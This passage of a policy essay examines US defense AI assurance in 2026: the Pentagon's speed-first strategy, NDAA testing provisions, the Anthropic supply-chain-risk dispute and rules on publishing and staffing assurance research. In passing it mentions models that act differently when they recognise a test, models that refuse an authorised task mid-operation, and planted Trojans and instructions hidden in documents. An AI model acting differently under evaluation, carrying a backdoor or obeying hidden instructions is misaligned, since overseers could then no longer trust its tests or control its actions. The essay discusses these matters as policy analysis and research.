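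He describes an objective model as one that gives truthful answers without "ideological 'tuning'". A buyer should want truthful answers, but a model could pass that benchmark and still misread a map or obey instructions that an enemy has hidden in a document. If CDAO's remaining testers spend their time on objectivity, they will have less time to test for these other faults.

### The January 2026 strategy

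Hegseth's memorandum of January 9, 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, was one of three he issued together, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Under the heading "Speed Wins", he told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

He doesn't define "alignment". He may well have meant aligning AI systems with human goals, which is the subject of the CNAS paper that quotes the phrase. But he could have meant that offices shouldn't wait until they all agree. The sentence is in a passage about how quickly the department works, and elsewhere in the memorandum he uses "aligned" and "aligns" for plans and policies that agree with each other. On either reading, he is saying that a program should go ahead while somebody still has doubts.

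He is clearer about testing, listing "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate when they inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding, and he tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must hold a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. DARPA and CDAO report to the same under secretary, so one official is responsible for assurance research, getting AI into use, and removing tests that slow it down.

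The board can waive the department's own rules, which probably include most of what the Pentagon has written about testing AI, but not the operational tests that the law requires for major weapons. Hegseth made the same distinction in his order to DOT&E, where he told the office to stop whatever the law didn't require. Under both documents, tests that Congress has put into law are much better protected than tests that depend on department policy.

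The Department of War also set measures of success that reward use. CDAO must report on how fast the seven leading projects deploy, and later funding decisions will depend mainly on how much people use each system and how it affects missions. If testers find that an AI planning tool fails in mountains and commanders there stop using it, the drop in usage counts against the tool, even though the testers and commanders did the right thing. A program manager who understands this has less reason to look for such failures.

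The case for speed is serious. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering, has argued that the department used too little AI in the past. Soldiers may die for lack of a useful tool, and testers rarely count those deaths. The Pentagon's testing is also slow for reasons unrelated to safety. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations on testing policy, including that programs should involve testers when they plan a purchase and should test repeatedly as a system develops. The department fully agreed with seven of them but hadn't acted on any by August, according to the lawmakers' letter.

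Traditional tests may not be possible on the schedule Hegseth wants. He told CDAO to have the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. Suppose a company releases a model every three months and an operational test takes six months. If the test starts when the first model enters service, the department will have replaced that model twice by the time the testers report on it.

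The best response is probably to test each new version automatically and then monitor it in use. Assured Autonomy worked on monitoring, and TrojAI's testers checked thousands of models automatically, so rapid deployment could increase demand for assurance research. But that would happen only if a model's failure in the automatic tests delayed its deployment, which the memorandum does not require.

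### What Congress wrote into the 2026 defense act

Congress had taken a different approach in the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, three weeks before Hegseth signed his strategy. Section 1533, which AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) reproduces, requires a team under the head of CDAO to write a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models. The framework must cover performance, documentation, testing procedures, security and "compliance with ethical principles". It must also let the department use other agencies' assessments, which could include CAISI's.

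The deadlines are slow compared with the strategy's:

| Date | Requirement |
|---|---|
| June 1, 2026 | Set up the team |
| June 1, 2027 | Finish the assessment framework |
| January 1, 2028 | Finish assessing all major AI systems |
| December 31, 2030 | Close the team and hand its duties to another office |

Between the strategy and the deadline for the framework, the department could spend nearly 17 months deploying new models within 30 days of release.

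The section has other weaknesses. It doesn't require DOT&E to have a seat on the team, although the Secretary could add it. An AI system counts as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, among other conditions. A targeting aid that 40 officers use at one headquarters would not qualify, though a personnel chatbot easily could. The Secretary must assess the major systems and brief Congress, but the section doesn't require him to withdraw a system that performs badly.

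Section 1535 deals with systems more advanced than today's, including artificial general intelligence. The section doesn't define that term, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), it creates a committee under the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must propose guardrails to keep "appropriate human decision making" as far as practical, and examine whether people will be able to override such systems. This is closer to alignment than anything else in the act. The committee must report by January 31, 2027, and its authority ends on December 31 of that year. The department must publish the unclassified part of the report.

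Two further sections of the act require the intelligence agencies to track the safety, fairness and trustworthiness of their AI systems and to set testing standards according to risk, as Lawfare explains. The act also gives Congress more oversight of autonomous weapons, including access to the Pentagon's legal analysis.

Congress put AI testing into law, so the Barrier Removal Board can't waive it. But Congress gave the main job to the office Hegseth has told to speed up deployment, and let that office decide how demanding the tests should be.

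### The 2027 act so far

Lawmakers have pursued both speed and caution in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, which is not yet law. A House subcommittee released its part of the bill in May 2026. One section would require CDAO to set up a framework for deploying AI models quickly. Another would create a program to report and investigate AI incidents, which could give researchers better evidence of how systems fail in practice if some of the reports are unclassified.

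A third section would require new policies on autonomous weapons and on AI that influences decisions to use force. These policies would have to cover testing, human involvement and "rapid revalidation", which means quickly rechecking a system after it changes. Unlike section 1533, this section could apply to the targeting aid with only 40 users, because its scope depends on what a system does rather than how many people use it.

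The subcommittee also wants the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to certify each year whether the armed services and defense agencies have proposed enough money for basic research, applied research and advanced technology development. If he finds a budget inadequate, the Secretary would have to tell Congress. That would at least make it awkward to repeat cuts like those the Army's research accounts faced in the 2027 request, though an under secretary who agrees with the cuts could certify the budget as adequate.

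In mid-November, House and Senate negotiators still had to agree on a final bill. Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections, were due to take over in January, and had promised close oversight of the Pentagon, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The two parties were also far from agreeing on total defense spending. Senator Tim Kaine expected the authorization and the spending bill to "get resolved at the same time", Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported. The budget dispute could therefore delay the AI sections, though it has little to do with them.

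### The dispute with Anthropic

A developer can also restrict how the Pentagon uses its system. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. In later talks, it asked for assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose.

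Hegseth made this a general rule in his January strategy. He called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services. The talks with Anthropic failed. In February he and President Trump accused the company of endangering national security, and the government designated it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon keep a supplier's products out of its systems. The department then began removing Claude.

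Part of the Pentagon's case is that Congress and elected leaders set the limits on military force, and a company that adds its own limits takes some of that power without a vote. The department also argued that the restrictions made Claude unreliable. If a model refuses an authorized task in the middle of an operation, people could die, and the military can't easily test for a refusal that the developer might add later.

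Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its opinions. It said its designation as a supply chain risk violated its right to free speech, misused a national security law and bypassed the normal process for canceling contracts, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Its supporters could add that lawful use is a weak standard where no law covers the use. The Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons are in a directive, which the department can rewrite without asking Congress.

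Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two separate legal powers. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. She concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of the company for criticizing them, and had no real basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

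ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority reasoned that because Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, the department could reasonably fear that it would build in others. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She didn't think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

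The ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring contractors from using it in defense work. It didn't stop the rest of the government from using the model, and Judge Lin's decision remained in force. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The judges' disagreement is close to a question about assurance. A company that can change a model's behavior after the sale could, in principle, plant a Trojan, and a careful buyer should worry about that. But a Trojan is hidden, and Anthropic had told the department what it didn't want Claude to do. A buyer can test for a known restriction and choose another model for the tasks it rules out.

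The majority's view could also make developers less open. Developers often have the best evidence on whether a model is reliable enough to choose targets without a person, which is an assurance question. A company that has seen its model fail at such tasks might want to forbid them. After this case, it may fear losing the Pentagon's business over a written restriction, and either sell the model without one or stay out of defense work. The Pentagon could reduce this risk by asking developers for evidence of failures and leaving the decision to its own testers, but it has cut DOT&E, its most independent testing office.

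### Whether steady research is enough

The department can pay for assurance research while it weakens the offices that act on the results, because the money is in separate accounts controlled by different officials. The 2027 request, for example, would raise DARPA's budget and cut DOT&E's. A professor with a DARPA contract might not notice the cut to DOT&E.

The research would do less good, though, if the department cut its testing staff. Suppose 100 military systems each have one serious fault. Testers examine 90 of them with methods that find the fault half the time, so they catch 45 faults. Research then raises that rate to 80 percent, but the department cuts the testing staff, who now examine only 50 systems and catch 40 faults. As in this invented example, a research program can succeed while the people who use the weapons become less protected.

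The two kinds of work also depend on each other. A testing office tells researchers which problems come up in real systems, and its power to delay a program gives contractors a reason to adopt better methods. Without that pressure, a contractor may see a new verification tool as an extra expense. This reliance on testing offices weakens the third premise of the argument for defense funding, that military missions create a demand for assurance. Soldiers still want their systems to work, but that demand reaches researchers mainly through officials who can insist on evidence.

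Civilians can still benefit from research that the Pentagon ignores, as long as the researchers publish it. Someone who mainly cares about civilian AI might therefore accept DARPA's money without worrying much about the testing office. But for making military AI safer, how many testers the Pentagon employs and whether they can delay a system matter at least as much as DARPA's budget.

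## Classification, eligibility and researchers' willingness to take part

Whether researchers may publish depends largely on the rules the government sets for an award before the work starts. Anyone may read fundamental research, and foreign students can usually work on it. Only people with security clearances may see classified research. Several other restrictions fall between these two, so an unclassified project can still be closed to most of the people who could check it.

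### From open research to secret work

President Reagan set the basic rule in September 1985, in the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), better known as National Security Decision Directive 189. He defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and wanted those results to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control, the agency had to classify the work, and was supposed to decide this before making the award. It couldn't stop a professor from sharing unclassified results unless a statute allowed it.

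The worry at the time was that the Soviet bloc was collecting technology from American universities. A National Academy of Sciences study, sponsored by the Pentagon and NSF in 1982, found that a significant amount of US technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had played only a minor part. According to *Militarily Critical Technologies List*, the Pentagon then proposed to treat academic work in its 6.1 and 6.2 accounts as fundamental research. It reaffirmed the policy in *Contracted Fundamental Research* (2008), a memo to the armed services and defense agencies.

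The protection is incomplete because agencies are supposed to review their awards periodically for potential classification, so a team can lose its freedom to publish partway through an award. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described universities' relief at Reagan's policy but found a loophole in it.

Suppose a university team studies how to fool the kind of classifier surveillance drones use to label vehicles. If the team works with public pictures, the study is fundamental research. Then the Army offers unreleased photographs of its own camouflaged trucks and marks them as controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified information that a law or government policy requires agencies to protect. The team would have to keep the pictures on approved computers and couldn't put the dataset online.

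Export control restricts the transfer of military technology, and some civilian technology, to other countries. If a professor shows controlled technical data to an Indian student in her own laboratory, the law generally treats this as an export to India, and she may need a license. Fundamental research is largely exempt. COGR, an association of research universities, read Reagan's directive in its handout *The Goal Protecting Fundamental Research* (2001) as excluding such research from export-control limits on both participation and publication.

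A university can lose this exemption by agreeing to a publication review clause that lets the sponsor approve or block its papers, even if the sponsor never objects to any. The university may then need licenses for its foreign students.

If the pictures came from a spy satellite, they would probably be classified. Clearances normally go only to citizens, and many universities don't allow classified work on campus. MIT does most of its classified work at Lincoln Laboratory, which it runs separately.

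| Restriction | Publication | Replication | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fundamental research) | The team decides what to publish and when | Anyone can try, given the same models and data | Foreign students can usually take part |
| Publication review | The sponsor must approve each paper | Outsiders can repeat only what the sponsor releases | A dissertation may have to wait for approval |
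| Export control | The team can't release controlled technical data freely | Foreign laboratories may need a license | A foreign student may need a license, even on campus |
| CUI | The team must leave the protected information out | Only laboratories that may hold the data can repeat the work | Sponsors often exclude foreign students |
| Classification | Only cleared readers with a need to know can see the results | Only cleared laboratories can repeat the work | Students without a clearance can't take part |

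One project can face several of these at once. A classified project may still produce an open paper if the team can separate the general method from the secret data.

### How open AI Forge's results would be

AI Forge is near the open end of this range. In June 2026 DARPA described it as fundamental research. GovSignals encourages teams to release their work under Apache 2.0, a license that lets anyone use, change or sell the software as long as they keep its legal notices. Teams can use a similar license if the government approves. DARPA was a little less open in its original request for information, where it expected teams to share their intellectual property with the other participants, "preferably" under an open-source license.

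The security requirements are also light. Universities must meet the lowest level of the Pentagon's cybersecurity standard, which covers basic precautions such as controlling who can log in. Handling controlled unclassified information (CUI) requires much more. A university that hasn't finished setting up a compliant system can still apply.

A license governs only what others may do with work a team has released. A team could publish one good detector under Apache 2.0 and say nothing about six others that failed. Outsiders may also be unable to repeat an experiment on a company's model if the company has since changed or withdrawn the model. DARPA wants AI Forge to leave behind shared tools and repeatable benchmarks. That would require teams to publish failures and record exactly which version of a model they tested.

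In the June request, DARPA also asked whether each university could handle CUI and classified research. It didn't explain why, but the obvious reason would be follow-on work for a particular agency. A team might therefore finish an open project and find that some of its members can't work on the next one. DARPA asked which contract terms tended to keep universities from signing within 30 days and gave publication restrictions as an example, so it presumably knew that some universities would object to them.

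### A team whose leader has an H-1B visa

The rules about people are stricter. Suppose Ananya Rao, an Indian citizen, is an assistant professor on an H-1B visa, a temporary work visa for skilled employees. She has an idea for detecting language models that behave differently when they recognize a test. She works with a Canadian postdoctoral researcher who has permanent residence, and with two doctoral students, one American and one Chinese. (The team is invented, but the rules come from GovSignals.)

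Rao's university first has to choose her abstract over those of other groups on campus, because it may submit only one per cycle. If two groups send separate abstracts, the program evaluates only the first one that meets the requirements. For the June request, the University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* asked researchers on campus to describe their work so that the research office could write a single response. A process like this probably favors established groups that the research office already knows. Rao could instead join another university's team, which doesn't count against her own university's limit.

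Suppose the university picks Rao's idea. Only citizens and permanent residents can be the principal investigator (PI), who leads the project, or a co-PI, so she can't be either. Daniel Cole, an American colleague who works on robot navigation, agrees to be the PI. For a year, he has to spend at least 20 percent of his working time, or almost two and a half months, on a subject that Rao knows much better. She becomes the technical lead, which the rules allow. Under the wording of the June request, she might not have been able to take that role either, because DARPA then expected to limit "key research personnel" to citizens and permanent residents as well.

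The Canadian, the Chinese student and Rao must then each submit a justification for taking part, fill in a second form and upload two identity documents. The Canadian has to do this even though, as a permanent resident, he could have led the project. The team can name all three in its abstract, but each needs approval before taking part in the pitch phase. If the student's approval doesn't arrive in time, the team has to go ahead without her.

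Only a PI or co-PI may present at Pitch Day, so Cole has to explain Rao's idea to the governing council. If somebody asks why her method wouldn't simply flag unusual prompts, Rao, who has thought most about it, won't be the one presenting.

If the team wins, fundamental research status should let Rao publish the results and both students use them in their dissertations. On a project with CUI, the Chinese student might have had to leave. But the credit for leading a DARPA-funded project will go to Cole rather than Rao, and universities consider this when they decide on tenure. She might reasonably take her next idea to NSF, which generally hasn't required the leaders of its ordinary grants to be citizens or permanent residents.

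The leadership rule may conflict with Reagan's policy. He ruled out restrictions on "the conduct or reporting" of unclassified fundamental research unless a statute provides for them, and limiting who may lead a project looks like a restriction on its conduct. The government could reply that every funder decides whom to pay, and that Rao can still do the same research with other funding. That may be a good legal answer, but the program could still miss out on the best person to lead the project.

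Another DARPA program gives professors a financial reason to prefer students who are "U.S. Persons", which generally means citizens or permanent residents. Its award for young faculty pays up to $250,000 a year, and DARPA may add up to $350,000 for a graduate student who meets that definition. The extra money might sway a professor who would otherwise have chosen Rao's Chinese student.

### Foreign ties and the audits of 2026

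Citizens have to go through security checks too. DARPA reviews the key personnel named in fundamental research proposals, under department-wide rules that the Department of War updated in 2026. The rules refer to 13 lists of prohibited entities, including Chinese military companies and certain foreign universities.

If Cole's proposal includes a colleague at a listed Chinese university, the department can't fund it, although an assistant secretary can waive part of the ban when that serves national security. If Cole only co-wrote a paper with someone at that university three years ago, the department expects steps to reduce the risk, but officials aren't supposed to reject the proposal for this reason alone. In the same rules, the department describes international collaboration as important for fundamental research.

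The case for such checks is stronger than the 1982 study suggests. Investigators for the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found about 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that involved collaboration with Chinese entities, according to the committee's *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations*. More than 700 of these involved entities tied to China's defense research and industry. Anyone can read a published paper, but a co-author also learns which approaches failed and may see the data and code months earlier. That could be a real advantage when the research is about attacking AI systems.

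In the Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*, Under Secretary Emil Michael announced more spot checks, a shared database of risk reviews and, where practicable, automated vetting. Later in 2026, the department ordered 30 academic institutions to audit their ties to foreign entities of concern and report by August 31. To stay eligible for federal research money, they had to plan how to reduce the risks, including by ending problematic partnerships. ClearanceJobs reported that Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected to the implication that universities were poor partners on security.

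Like the stop-work orders of 2025, the audits could make a researcher ineligible for funding because of what someone in another department did. But with the audits, universities could see what the government wanted and had a way to comply.

### What outsiders lose when results stay secret

Keeping some test results secret can make a method look better than it is. Suppose researchers test a Trojan detector on 40 public models and 40 military ones, each containing one Trojan. It finds 36 in the public models but only 16 in the military ones, and the military results stay secret. A hospital that reads the published paper will think the detector finds 90 percent of Trojans, when the figure for all 80 models is 65 percent. The hospital's models may be more like the military ones, and its staff wouldn't know to check.

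Keeping failures secret also wastes other researchers' time. If a team learns that a popular method stops working when a model is trained further, but can't publish this, five other teams may spend a year rediscovering it. Secret datasets prevent outsiders from checking whether a good score came from a good method or an easy test. TrojAI's public datasets made such checks possible.

Still, some findings should stay unpublished, at least for a time. If a team discovers a pattern that makes a fielded drone mistake ambulances for tanks, publishing the pattern could get people killed before anyone fixes the drone. Software security researchers often handle this by telling the manufacturer first and publishing after a repair or an agreed delay. That works less well for AI. There may be no good repair, as TrojAI's teams found with large language models, so a rule to publish only after a fix could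 mean never publishing.

A team can usually publish more than it might think. It could describe the method and give the failure rate, but withhold the working pattern and the name of the drone. Machine-learning researchers seem open to such a compromise. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that 59 percent of those they surveyed supported review before publication for work that might do harm. About 84 percent thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22 percent said the same of the trained model.

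It also matters who reviews the paper. Independent researchers would mainly consider whether the result could help an attacker. An official whose office bought the drone would also consider how bad the result makes the office look. He may believe that his concern is security, but outsiders can't check whether it is, because the evidence is in the paper he has blocked.

Classified assurance research is even harder to judge. The secret budgets of the Pentagon and IARPA could contain a great deal of it or very little. Cleared testers can check the work, and members of the intelligence committees can ask about it in private, but outsiders can't count the projects, see which ones ended early, or find out whether the methods were good. They therefore can't use this research as evidence for or against the claim that defense agencies are steady funders of AI assurance.

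### Who would take the money

Universities seem eager to take part. Many answered DARPA's request about AI Forge, and the competition for MURI awards shows that plenty of professors want Pentagon money for basic research. But a senior administrator had to authorize each AI Forge response, so the responses are weak evidence of whether the university's machine-learning researchers want to take part. Two older surveys asked people in the field directly.

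*“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (2020), by Aiken, Kagan and Page of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports a spring 2020 survey of AI professionals at US companies. They used LinkedIn to find people with AI skills in six metropolitan areas and emailed about 4,000 of them, but only 160 responded. Of those, 38 percent felt positive about working on an AI project with Pentagon funding, 39 percent were neutral and 24 percent were negative. Only 7 percent were extremely negative.

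These percentages come from the 140 people who answered the question, out of 4,000 contacted, so the positive group was about 53 people. Aiken and colleagues tested whether mentioning defense in the invitation put people off and found no clear difference. Respondents also resembled the wider group in location, employer size and type of work. But Aiken and colleagues warn that people who ignored the survey may have had different opinions, and they present the results as a first step.

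The answers about particular kinds of work are probably more useful for AI assurance. Respondents were more willing to work on humanitarian projects than on battlefield or office ones, and more willing if the funding was solely for basic research. About 40 percent said stronger commitments on safety and privacy would make them more willing. The most persuasive reasons to accept were interesting research and the chance to do good, and the most common reasons to refuse were worries about causing harm or about how the Pentagon would use the technology. A program like AI Forge, with open research on making AI safer, has most of what these people wanted. However, about a fifth of those who stated their citizenship weren't US citizens, so some willing researchers might not have been allowed to lead a project.

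Zhang and colleagues surveyed academic and industry researchers in September and October 2019. They wrote to 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 of them, or 17 percent, completed at least part of the survey. It asked how respondents felt about other researchers doing military work, and didn't ask whether they would accept Pentagon money themselves. The answers depended heavily on the application:

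- 58 percent strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons.
- 6 percent strongly opposed work on military logistics.
- 31 percent said they would resign, or threaten to, if their own organization decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons.

Respondents doing research in the United States gave the US military an average trust score of 0.73 out of 3 for shaping AI in the public interest, compared with 1.56 from the American public. But 68 percent of the researchers wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority. Many of them would therefore have thought military-funded assurance research was important but distrusted its funder.

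A third survey found similar attitudes to the military. In 2021, the research organization RAND asked software engineers and other technical staff about hypothetical scenarios for military AI. According to iHLS's *AI for Military Uses*, the scenarios varied in how close the system was to the battlefield, how destructive it was and how much people supervised it. RAND concluded that the divide between the military and the technology industry was narrower than many people thought. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* later compared this survey with CSET's own and found that the two agreed on several points.

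All three surveys predate ChatGPT and are now out of date. In 2018 Google gave up a Pentagon contract for image recognition after thousands of employees protested. By 2026 it had agreed to provide AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. Companies have become much more willing to do military work, but their employees may not have. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude could have made some researchers warier of military work, and others more convinced that safety researchers should be involved in it.

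Some people in the alignment field have urged their colleagues to join. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a June 2026 LessWrong post, calls the program "a crucial step" toward getting alignment research into government and military systems, and reprints a letter from DARPA's program manager, Matthew Marge. Others disagree, including Mordechai Rorvig, who objected to AE Studio's DARPA project. A few posts aren't enough to tell how common either view is.

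Researchers who refuse to take part because they distrust the Pentagon's purposes are probably also the most likely to ask whether a targeting aid should exist, or whose intent it should follow. If they stay away, a defense program could fill every place with excellent researchers and still have few who would raise those questions.
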